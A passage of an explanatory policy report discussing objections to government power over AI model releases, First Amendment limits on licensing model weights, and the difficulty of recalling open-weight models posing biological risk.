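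One objection is that any power to hold up a release gives the government leverage over the company. The James Madison Institute fears that a president could start by asking for reasonable safety measures and end by demanding control over what a model may say. Court review would reduce this danger but not remove it, because a company that is losing revenue every day may prefer to give in. The evidence for a biological risk may also be too sensitive to publish, so judges might have to hear part of a case in private.

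The Constitution may also limit what Congress can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections regardless. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate models with public weights. This leaves a gap in the government's control over biological risk. It was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in a day because Anthropic still controlled them, but it could not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.
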